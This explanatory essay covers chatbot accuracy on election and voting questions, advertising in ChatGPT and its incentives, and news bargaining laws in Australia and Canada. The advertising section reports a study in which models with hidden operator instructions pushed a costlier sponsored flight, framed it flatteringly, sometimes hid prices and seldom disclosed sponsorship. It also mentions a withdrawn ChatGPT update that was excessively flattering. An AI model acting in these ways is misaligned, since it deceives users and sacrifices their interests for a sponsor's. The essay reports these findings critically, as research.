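People often misremember what they have heard, and a good answer would correct them. One question, altered to include such a mistake, asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC's article attributed its figure of 53% to a different organisation, so the right choice was that there was not enough information. GPT-5 got 19% of such questions right, hardly better than guessing among the six options, and accepted the mistake in 64% of cases.

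Chatbots did much better in a test with cruder falsehoods. In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions based on false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise.

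NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, and counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Chatbots still failed less often than search pages. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, though Google's summaries failed less often than Microsoft's. This is less comforting because people see those summaries without choosing to ask a chatbot.

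The difference between the two tests probably depends on whether anyone had published a correction. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, had already written fact-checks of the stories NPR used, but nobody had reason to publish an article explaining that the Heritage Foundation had not produced a particular number.

Evidence from US elections fits this explanation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models with leading questions about disputed election claims in ten states. The models rejected the misleading claim in 91% of their English answers. They did best on well-known fraud allegations, which journalists had checked many times. Five of the six failed to reject a misleading claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's postal ballots) in North Carolina. Models are likely to do even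 worse on a rumour about a town council that no reporter has looked into.

### Questions about how to vote

De la Fuente and colleagues also asked 15 practical questions about voting in each state, in English and Spanish, in June 2026. They compared the answers with the rules election officials publish. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were right in substance but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong.

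OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Recent changes in the law caused many of the errors. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a postal ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written it wrongly. Every model gave the old rule in at least one language. In Arizona, voters had five calendar days for 2026 to fix a signature that officials could not verify. Every model except Gemini said they had five business days, so a voter who followed that advice could miss the deadline and lose her vote.

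The answers were better when the question named the problem, so voters who don't know about a problem, and most need a warning, are the least likely to get one. Utah asks for four identifying digits on postal ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by post, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained what happens if they are missing.

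In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. Most of the extra failures were omissions, which are hard for readers to notice. The models used much the same mix of sources in both languages, so the switch to foreign sources that explained the Hindi gap doesn't seem to be the cause here. Literal translation caused some of the problems, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

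The ten states give a harsher picture than the whole country would, because the researchers chose them partly for their recent changes and disputes. The researchers also asked each question once and reached five of the models through developer software, which may lack safeguards the companies add to their apps.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested the versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews that ordinary users see. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, it found no errors in 402 answers. The second round covered only three of the original six states, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

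Accurate answers were not always useful. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39% of its answers. The share was 88% for questions about where to vote, which it would need the user's address to answer, but only 34% for other questions. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates for governor 89% of the time, and Google's AI did so 44% of the time. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and every answer about its race for governor left some out. An omission presumably hurts a little-known challenger more than an incumbent whose name voters already recognise.

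Around 2 February, Google began replacing many of its written answers about elections with lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, which should benefit websites that lose clicks to Overviews. But the new format had no text identifying the official link for voters. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the response cited accuracy, publishers' concerns and making money. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a chatbot has no inside information about its owner's decisions.

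### Why error rates run from 0% to 90%

In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a much worse result. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on 90% of Forum AI's election questions. Chatbots' error rates are unlikely to have gone from zero in February to 90% in May and 12% in June, so the table shows what each test counted as a failure.

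| Test, 2026 | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | A factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | An outdated or wrong answer | 12% |
| The same answers | An outdated, wrong or incomplete answer | 29% |
| Forum AI, from Bloomberg Law, May | At least one factual error | almost 36% |
| The same test | An error, bias or a poor choice of sources | 90% |

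In both tests that appear twice, changing only the grading standard more than doubles the rate. Forum AI used a broad standard. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, an answer could fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. Such an answer can still give the voter correct facts. European public broadcasters also graded both sourcing and accuracy when they audited assistants in 2025, so their headline rate is not a rate of false statements either.

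It also matters whether researchers count answers or claims. NPR cites research in which about one in nine of the individual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources they cited. States United cites a test for *The New York Times* that put the rate of unsupported answers between 37% and 56%. These results look far apart, but they are compatible. If each claim has a one in nine chance of lacking support, regardless of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is

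1 − (8/9)^*n*

which is 38% for four claims and 56% for seven. A longer answer is therefore more likely to fail, even if each sentence in it is just as reliable.

The choice of questions has a similar effect. Suzgun and colleagues asked for details from particular articles, and de la Fuente and colleagues picked states with complicated rules. States United asked common questions, such as when the primary was.

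Chatbots change quickly. In 2024 the civic group AfricTivistes asked five chatbots about Senegal's parliamentary election in French and Wolof, and none could take account of recent events. Most leading chatbots now search the web. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) treats Forum AI's result as a sign that chatbots had not improved in over a year, but it compares tests with different questions and standards. When States United repeated its own test, it found an improvement. Newer models have since replaced most of those named here, so the exact scores are out of date, but chatbots' dependence on finding the right source will probably last longer.

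Most of these audits used new accounts or no account, while real users have histories that may affect the answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on an MIT project that studies this. The researchers say it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

### Local news and local government

If answers depend on sources, it matters whether assistants find local ones. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared three search engines with four language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar). They asked about 1,901 events in nine countries and varied the language of the question and the user's apparent location.

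When people asked in their own language from their own country, 41.3% of the news outlets in the search engines' results were domestic. For language models, the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. At worst, a Peruvian or Chilean who switches from a search engine to an assistant would see about 30 domestic outlets in every 100 instead of 41. The models also mostly drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines for questions in English. Results in the local languages were mixed, and Grok drew on a wider range than the search engines.

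These models were already old when the study appeared in November 2026, and the events dated from the spring of 2025. Kerche and colleagues also examined where the sources came from, not whether the answers were right. A foreign news agency can report a Peruvian election accurately, but it is much less likely to have sent anyone to a town council meeting. It may also give a different figure from the local press, as the example of the Indian sailors shows.

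There is less evidence on local politics in the United States. An article on LSE's American politics blog, USAPP (2025), finds that generative AI tends to skew its answers about elections towards the national level and can invent answers to questions that need nuance. Suzgun and colleagues also found that failures to find any relevant source were mostly about very local details. Questions about voting rules are probably easier for chatbots, because officials, charities and journalists all publish guides to them. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to less visible parts of government, where local journalism has shrunk.

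A planned trial may fill part of this gap. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a test of VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that answers questions about the contests on a voter's own ballot. The researchers will measure whether VoteMate gives people the knowledge they need to vote and compare its accuracy and neutrality with those of general models.

None of these trials or audits measures whether chatbots change how officials behave, or whether voters who use an assistant become more likely to remove an official who performs badly. An MIT project described by Fortune (2025) collected more than 16 million answers from a dozen models during the 2024 campaign, but it did not record what politicians did in response.

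Such effects will be hard to isolate because ChatGPT became available in every congressional district on the same day, whereas Craigslist and television spread from city to city. Researchers may instead have to look for differences in how well assistants can answer, for example between states that publish legislators' votes in a form that search tools can read and states that don't. They could then check whether legislators in the first group miss fewer votes as more of their constituents start using assistants, much as Myers did with newspapers.

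## Advertising in ChatGPT: how the source of revenue shapes answers

US newspapers earned two to five times as much from advertisers as from readers in every year from 1956 to 2012. ChatGPT at first earned its revenue from subscribers and business customers, and it carried no ads until 9 February 2026. With less than a year of data, it is hard to judge whether advertising revenue will change its answers. The record for newspapers is much longer, but newspapers differ from assistants in ways that affect the comparison.

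### How the ads work

According to Storyboard18, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort". In January 2026 he justified it by citing the cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who would rather not pay. The ads began in the United States for adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have none. Free users can switch the ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation.

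To choose an ad, OpenAI's software compares the topic and intent of the conversation with each ad's text, the page it links to and hints from the advertiser. If the user allows it, the software also draws on past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants over several messages and that an auction follows. The ranking rule seems to have changed during the year. In February, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to put the most relevant ad first, but its later help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors.

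OpenAI says ads do not influence answers. The ads run on systems separate from the chat model and appear below the answer with a label. ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad, but do not see conversations.

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue, the current pace projected over a full year, at $1 billion. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

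Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, compared with $96 for a year of Go. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's total annualised revenue was heading above $40 billion, so ads supplied about a fortieth of it. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives the company's goals for ad revenue as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If dependence on advertisers changes how a company designs its answers, 2026 is probably too early to see it.

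### The rules on politics

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (20 November 2026 version) bans ads for or against candidates, parties, referendums, public policies and positions on contested social issues. It also bans ads that encourage or discourage voting. Government bodies can't advertise at all, so a county election office can't pay to remind people of a registration deadline.

OpenAI is less clear about which conversations carry no ads. Its help page says that ads are not eligible to appear near politics, but its ad policies give narrower examples: political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilisation. A voter who asks how a school bond would change her property tax is doing none of these. OpenAI says its examples are not exhaustive and that a passing mention of a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out an ad, so it could decide either way.

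SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by a company that sells software to marketers, found ads on prompts it classed as "News & Politics". More than half of these ads were unrelated to the prompt. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its own rule, because the study was about commercial prompts, and the "News & Politics" class might include questions such as which newspaper subscription to buy.

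OpenAI has already relaxed its ad placement rules once. Search Engine Journal reports that in April the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though political content stayed off limits. The policy describes political ads as "currently" disallowed. Campaigns would probably pay well to reach undecided voters as they ask about an election, so the ban costs OpenAI more revenue as ChatGPT's audience grows.

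### What outsiders have measured

The most detailed independent study of ads in ChatGPT examines who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution by three of the four researchers, summarises the study, and Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the method. The researchers set up 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and races, and held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three for every 100 conversations. SE Ranking saw ads on 26% of its prompts, presumably because it asked the kind of question that advertisers pay for.

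Ads in the Brookings researchers' study were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI says they are. Most promoted an advertiser rather than a particular product, and retail and information companies placed 57% of the ads.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads, regardless of the race they represented. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that rate holds, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher would have about 0.36 times the odds (0.98^50). The researchers can't tell whether the income pattern comes from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences in what the accounts discussed. They found no significant relationship between race and seeing ads, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

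SE Ranking tested the separation in another way, by checking whether advertisers also appeared in the answers. Search Engine Land reports that 3.6% of advertisers appeared as a source for the answer above their ad, and that answers mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.4% of the time. Whether these low figures are reassuring depends on how often ChatGPT mentions similar brands that didn't advertise. If it mentioned them 2% of the time, for example, 4.4% would be a cause for concern.

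Neither study could detect changes OpenAI might make to the model itself. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot see the training data or the fine-tuning, so they cannot check whether someone has slightly biased the answers. OpenAI could keep advertisers away from the answers and still train a model that produces more of the kind of conversations advertisers like.

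### When a company tells its assistant to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested what models do when their operator wants sponsors to benefit. They simulated a flight-booking assistant whose hidden instructions encouraged it, but did not require it, to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the assistant had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

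Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Among recent models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The recommendations apparently depended on how much the extra cost would hurt the user, since a simple rule in favour of sponsors would have produced similar rates for both groups.

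The models rarely lied about the flights, but some described the sponsored one in much more flattering terms, and some hid prices. Many also failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored, including GPT-5.1 in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Such concealment could break US law on deceptive advertising.

OpenAI says it gives its model no such instructions, so these results don't show how ChatGPT's ads work. They also partly measure how readily models follow mild requests from their operators, which is roughly what their makers intended. An airline's own booking assistant, for example, is supposed to sell the airline's seats. But the experiment shows that a company can change most models' recommendations by adding one sentence to the hidden instructions, and the user may see no sign of it.

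Users can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations if they know they need to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test and found that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long (a token is usually a word or part of one), defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table puts the prices side by side, which makes it hard to steer someone to the more expensive flight.

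Most people probably would not think to ask whether a chatbot's reply contains advertising. In the experiment in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 participants used a chatbot that wove personalised product ads into its replies. They struggled to detect the ads and preferred replies with hidden ads. Few clicked on the notice explaining the advertising, and more asked the chatbot to stop advertising.

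The technique has improved since then. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method for placing ads in the text of an answer and scores it partly on whether the ad interrupts the flow. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* ranks possible formats from obvious to hidden and puts OpenAI's labelled boxes at the obvious end. OpenAI has since started testing Sponsored Agents. According to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a user who clicks an ad can then talk with the business's own agent. The user knows who she is talking to, so this is still far from a hidden ad. But OpenAI also says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people, and in advertising a native format usually looks like the content around it.

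No published test appears to have used a political sponsor. OpenAI would have to drop both its ban on political ads and its separation of ads from answers before an advocacy group could pay to influence answers about a ballot measure, so this is a more distant risk than a flight recommendation biased toward a sponsor.

### What advertisers did to newspapers, and for them

Advertisers can affect what a medium covers without speaking to its editors. In David Strömberg's 2004 model, which Capozza and colleagues summarise, groups that are more valuable to advertisers receive more news coverage. Suppose a newspaper has room for one more story. Cuts to bus services interest 10,000 readers, each worth $20 a year in advertising, and new parking rules interest 6,000 drivers, each worth $50. Either story would persuade 1% of the readers it interests to keep buying the newspaper. The bus story would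 bring in $2,000 and the parking story $3,000, so the newspaper runs the parking story. Without advertising, if readers paid $30 each, the bus story would bring in $3,000 and the parking story $1,800.

A subscription also treats people unequally, because it leaves out those who can't afford it. In the example, bus passengers get more coverage only if they can pay as much as drivers.

This result about coverage only partly applies to assistants, because they don't have to ration space as newspapers do. A company that depended on advertisers might instead give the users those advertisers value more better models, higher limits or more work on their language. Nobody has shown that OpenAI does this, and the audit found more ads on the poorer accounts, which counts against the idea that advertisers want only rich users.

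Advertisers sometimes influence particular stories too. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) studied how US newspapers covered safety recalls by car manufacturers, and found that newspapers with more of a manufacturer's ads covered its recalls less. Recalls are a good test because a manufacturer wants less coverage of them, while the people who drive its cars want more. If manufacturers simply advertised where they had many customers, newspapers with more of their ads should have covered the recalls more.

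Competition between newspapers for readers reduced this bias, but competition from online platforms for advertising made it worse. A newspaper that is losing advertisers has more reason to please those that remain. Beattie and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths.

Governments also advertise. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) compared the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007 and found less coverage of government corruption in the newspapers and periods with more government advertising. The direction of causation is less certain than in the recall study, because a government may also reward newspapers that were already friendly. Still, the finding is a reason to think that OpenAI's ban on government ads is worthwhile, even though it also blocks reminders about registration.

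Advertising has also helped newspapers become independent of political parties. In the nineteenth century, many American newspapers belonged to a party or depended on its printing contracts. Maria Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, found that places with higher advertising revenue were more likely to have independent newspapers. Rich towns may have wanted independent newspapers for other reasons, so she also estimated the effect using local regulations on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected what newspapers could charge advertisers, and found a similar result.

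A newspaper with hundreds of small advertisers can risk offending one of them, unlike a newspaper that depends on a single party. ChatGPT is well placed by this standard. If 100,000 advertisers spent a total of $1 billion a year in equal shares, each would pay $10,000. The real distribution is surely much more uneven, but only an unusually large advertiser could threaten a company with $40 billion in revenue.

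Advertising can also improve what readers get. Angelucci and Cagé (2019), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, studied what happened after France allowed advertising on television in 1968. National newspapers suffered more than local ones because they carried more ads for the big brands that moved to television. Angelucci and Cagé compared the two groups between 1960 and 1974 and found that the national newspapers produced less journalistic content, employed fewer journalists, and charged subscribers less.

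Angelucci and Cagé use a model to explain why the newspapers did not improve in order to earn more from readers. When advertisers pay for each reader, a newspaper that attracts another reader with good journalism earns money from both her and the advertiser. Without the advertiser's payment, some of the journalism no longer pays for itself. Television was also becoming more popular in these years and may have drawn readers from national newspapers in particular, so the estimate could include some of that effect. The fall in staff is consistent with what happened to American newspapers when they lost their classified ads.

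OpenAI similarly argues that ads pay for a better free product. In the model *s* = *m* × *q*, anything that lets people ask more questions without paying raises *m*, and this probably matters most to people who would never buy a subscription. But ChatGPT's advertisers pay for computing and OpenAI's other costs, whereas a French newspaper's advertisers paid for reporters, whose work other media could then repeat. An advertiser who moves $1,000 from a local newspaper to ChatGPT therefore helps more people ask about the council but leaves the newspaper with less money to pay a reporter to attend its meetings.

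### Engagement and what people want on reflection

Online media earn more from advertising when people click, stay longer and return more often, which the industry calls engagement. Engagement is often a fair sign that people are getting what they want, and a company that measures it can save them time by showing them what they like sooner. It is a poor guide when people do things they later wish they hadn't, because an hour of reading counts as high engagement even if the person only meant to check one fact before bed and regrets staying up.

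There is good evidence that this is common on social media. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let some people in a randomised trial limit their own future screen time. Many used the limits and spent much less time on their phones, which they would have had no reason to do if they had been happy with their habits. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

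Capozza and colleagues describe two models of how companies make choices that affect their users. In one, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, a platform funded only by advertising may supply harmful content whenever it raises engagement, while one that needs subscribers to renew has less reason to. In the other, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show that a company that sincerely tries to please its users can still fail if it learns what they like from their clicks. The second model applies under any source of revenue.

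An invented example shows how this might work for an assistant. A user asks whether to repair or replace her old boiler. The assistant can give a complete answer in one reply, or spread it over four and end each with an offer to say more. Each reply costs the company 0.2 cents in computing. She has 20 such conversations a month if the assistant answers in one reply and 15 if it takes four, because the longer conversations annoy her.

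Suppose first that advertisers pay one cent each time an ad appears. A short conversation earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 cents and a long one earns 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 cents. Over a month, the long version earns much more than the short one, and it would earn less only if she cut back to fewer than five conversations.

Suppose instead that advertisers pay 50 cents a click. She clicks an ad after 2% of short answers and in 2.4% of long exchanges, because the later ads mostly repeat the first. The long exchange now earns 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 cents, half as much as the short one.

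Under a $20 subscription with no ads, the company's revenue from a user depends on whether she renews. If 95% of users like her renew after a month of short answers and 92% after a month of long ones, short answers are better for the company. But some users may take a long, friendly exchange as a sign that they are getting their money's worth. If 96% of these users renewed after a month of long answers, while still having 20 conversations, long answers would be better for the company.

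| Source of revenue | Short answers, profit per user a month | Long exchanges, profit per user a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ads, paid by view | $0.16 | $0.48 |
| Ads, paid by click | $0.16 | $0.06 |
| Subscription, users dislike long exchanges | $18.96 | $18.28 |
| Subscription, users enjoy long exchanges | $18.96 | $19.04 |

A subscription gives the company less reason to prolong conversations, because additional replies bring in no extra revenue and use computing it has to pay for. But its revenue still depends partly on things other than the quality of the answers, since people decide whether to renew based on how the product feels, and some forget to cancel. A subscription company also needs free users who might start paying, so it too wants people to come back often.

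How advertisers pay matters nearly as much as whether they pay. OpenAI says that payment by click and bidding for outcomes such as sales account for most campaigns, so the second row of the table describes its business better than the first. Payment by click creates a different incentive, which is to avoid answers that make users less likely to click on an ad. For example, a user who is correctly told that their boiler has five years left has little reason to click on an ad for a new one.

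OpenAI says it shows no ads beside political questions. This protects the answers from advertisers, but a free user's question about the school board then costs money to answer and earns nothing directly. A company that depended heavily on ads might put less effort into such answers, much as newspapers cut the political reporting that earned them least. OpenAI also uses the same model for all subjects, so training that prolongs conversations about boilers, where ads can appear, could also prolong conversations about elections. Both effects are guesses based on the incentives, and researchers have not yet looked for either in an assistant.

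OpenAI lists "We don't optimize for time spent" among its principles, but outsiders can't verify this. The company has also misjudged its users' interests before, when ChatGPT's revenue came from subscriptions and business customers. In April 2025, ten months before the first ad, it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later explained that it had made the mistake Kleinberg and colleagues describe, giving too much weight to short-term signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings.

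### OpenAI's rivals

SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic, whose revenue comes mainly from businesses and subscribers, criticised OpenAI's decision to sell ads and mocked it in Super Bowl commercials. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, so it had a commercial interest in the criticism.

Google is harder to classify because it shows ads in some of its AI products but not others. Two days before OpenAI announced its ads, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). But Google extended ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and SE Ranking found ads on 29% of commercial prompts in AI Mode, slightly more than in ChatGPT. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it can keep the Gemini app free of ads and still depend heavily on advertisers.

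So far, the quality of political answers does not correspond to the source of revenue. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about voting rules, OpenAI's model gave accurate and complete answers much more often than Anthropic's. They reached the models through developer software, which has no ads, so they compared companies and their models, not answers with and without advertising. The results suggest that other differences, such as how well a model searches the web, currently matter more than the source of revenue.

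### How to find out whether ads change answers

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February, in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, and in 26 more countries in October. Craigslist also spread in stages, and researchers could use this rollout in the same way. They could ask ChatGPT the same questions every week from free accounts in each country, then use difference-in-differences to estimate whether the arrival of ads changes how often it names a brand, recommends buying something or ends with an offer to continue.

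Comparing answers in countries with and without ads would show whether ads affect ChatGPT while it is writing an answer, but it would miss a change in training, because OpenAI uses the same models in both and the answers would change everywhere at once. To detect that, researchers would need to track answers for years and compare subjects that advertisers pay for with subjects they don't, such as a state senator's voting record. They would also need a baseline, which is easiest to collect now, while ads bring in only a small part of OpenAI's revenue.

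## Bargaining laws and AI licences: making technology companies pay for news

When advertisers move their money from newspapers to Google or ChatGPT, that money pays for computing instead of reporters. Australia and Canada have tried to return some of it to publishers through laws that push technology companies to pay for news. These laws cover search engines and social media, but publishers now want AI companies to pay too, and some of those companies have begun to do so without a law requiring it.

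### Australia's threat of arbitration

A newspaper that left Google would lose many of its readers, but its departure would barely affect Google. Australia's 2021 News Media Bargaining Code is meant to correct this imbalance. Molitorisz and Attard, in *Is Australia’s News Media Bargaining Code a Model for Saving Journalism?*, explain how it works. The Treasurer, the minister responsible for the economy, can "designate" a platform, which must then bargain with any registered news business that asks. If they can't agree within three months, they go to a mediator. If mediation fails, each side submits a final offer and a panel picks one of the two, with no right of appeal.

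Because the panel can't choose a figure between the two offers, extreme demands are risky. Suppose a publisher asks for $10 million a year, Google offers $4 million, and the panel thinks $6 million is fair. Google's offer is closer, so the publisher gets $4 million. If it had asked for $7 million, it would have received that amount. Both sides can work this out in advance, which gives them a reason to settle.

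No Treasurer had designated a platform by October 2024, because the threat of designation was enough to get platforms to sign deals. In February 2021 Facebook removed all news from its Australian service. In the negotiations that followed, the government agreed to make the Treasurer consider what a platform was already paying for news. Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, could then avoid designation by signing enough deals. Google signed 23 and Meta 13, and together they paid almost A$250 million a year. Google's share included an estimated A$70 million for News Corp, A$30 million each for Nine and Seven West Media, and A$12 million for the ABC, the main public broadcaster. Treasury's official review, *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code*, describes such agreements as highly unlikely without the code.

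The number of reporters the money paid for is harder to determine, because the contracts are secret and even the Treasury had no access to them. According to Crikey (2022), the ABC told the Treasury it had created 57 regional journalist positions, Solstice Media said it had hired three more journalists, and Guardian Australia said it had hired 40, though not with this money alone. The ABC's claim is the easiest to check, since the ABC opened in ten new places. Browne and Grudnoff's *Effect of news media bargaining code on journalism employment* found 46% more advertisements for journalists on a large job website than before the pandemic. Employers of all kinds were advertising more jobs as the pandemic eased, so the code may explain only part of that rise.

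In February 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, worth an estimated A$70 million a year. By the end of June, Nine, Seven West and News Corp had announced a combined 450 job cuts. Australian news executives named Meta as a key reason, though they had a motive to blame it because they were pressing the government to designate it. Google reportedly cut its deals by 40% that August and offered them for one year instead of three.

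The code may also have changed which news Australians saw. Freimane (2023), in *Substituting Away?*, recorded the front page of Google News for eight months before and after the code, using New Zealand and South Africa for comparison. A foreign site that had supplied 1% of the articles gained about a third of a percentage point. A domestic site of the same size lost less than a tenth of a point, which may be no real loss. The shift was strongest in world news, where a British or American article can easily replace an Australian one. Freimane found no significant change in Australian news, presumably because few foreign outlets cover it. That is reassuring for reporting on Australian politics, but the shift in world news suggests that a platform will look for free substitutes where it can find them.

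### Canada and the removal of news

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 also relies on bargaining backed by final-offer arbitration. It applies to large platforms that make news available, so a platform that carries no news owes nothing. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* notes that Meta responded by banning news. From August 2023, Canadians could no longer see or share news on Facebook and Instagram.

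Google continued to carry news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining. A non-profit body distributes the money, mainly according to how many journalists each news business employs. Broadcasters can receive at most 30% and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, at most 7%. This gives publishers some reason to hire, but the payments' effect on jobs is hard to isolate because they began after Facebook had stopped carrying the same publishers' news.

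Meta's ban is a useful natural experiment because it came from a dispute over a law, not from a change in what readers wanted. However, every Canadian outlet lost access at once, so there are no unaffected Canadian outlets for comparison. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that local outlets lost about 85% of their likes, comments and shares on Facebook, and national outlets lost about 64%. Almost half of the local outlets stopped posting there within four months.

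Outlets didn't make up the loss elsewhere, which is more informative than the fall on Facebook, since that was almost automatic. A year after the ban began, the Observatory estimated that outlets' engagement across all social media was 43% lower, and that Canadians were seeing news on Facebook and Instagram 11 million fewer times a day. About 30% of local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting. The readers American newspapers lost after Craigslist arrived mostly didn't replace their newspaper either.

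Only 22% of Canadians knew that Meta had banned news. Many still used Facebook and Instagram to follow politics, partly through screenshots of articles. The ban reduced how much reporting people came across, but engagement counts don't measure how much less they knew about their representatives. Local outlets lost more than national ones because they had fewer other ways to reach people. Meta was still blocking news in Canada in late 2025, while Google continued to pay for it.

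### Australia's second attempt

In August 2026 Australia passed a law to stop platforms from escaping the code by withdrawing news, an option that the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* calls a loophole. The News Bargaining Incentive charges large search and social media companies 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue, "whether or not they host a single news story" (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*).

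A company can reduce the charge by paying publishers directly. JWS's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026) explains that the company needs deals with at least eight news businesses, and that each dollar counts as $1.50 if paid to a large business and $2 if paid to a small or medium one. A company with A$1 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$27.5 million, but could cancel the charge by paying large publishers A$18.3 million.

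No single publisher's deal can offset more than a quarter of the charge. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the government had cut this limit to 17%, but restored it to a quarter after Nine and News Corp objected. Under this limit, four large publishers could receive nearly all the money as long as four others received something, although the law has rules against schemes to avoid the charge.

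If companies pay the charge instead, the government passes the money on. UTS (2026) describes the formula, which shares 90% of the money among publishers by the number of people they employ to find, check, report or edit news. Presenters and commentators don't count. Staff count as 1.2 each at regional publishers, those with less than A$50 million in revenue and those serving diverse communities. Recipients must keep their editorial numbers up for the following year. This addresses the main complaint about the 2021 deals, that nobody could tell whether the money reached journalism. But the direct deals have no such published formula, and the law makes them cheaper for companies than the charge.

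The law came into force on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*. How much it raises depends on what the platforms choose. Sarah Henderson, an opposition senator, said that when the rate was still 2.5%, the Treasury expected the scheme to raise A$200 million to A$250 million. If so, it would do little more than restore what publishers received in 2021.

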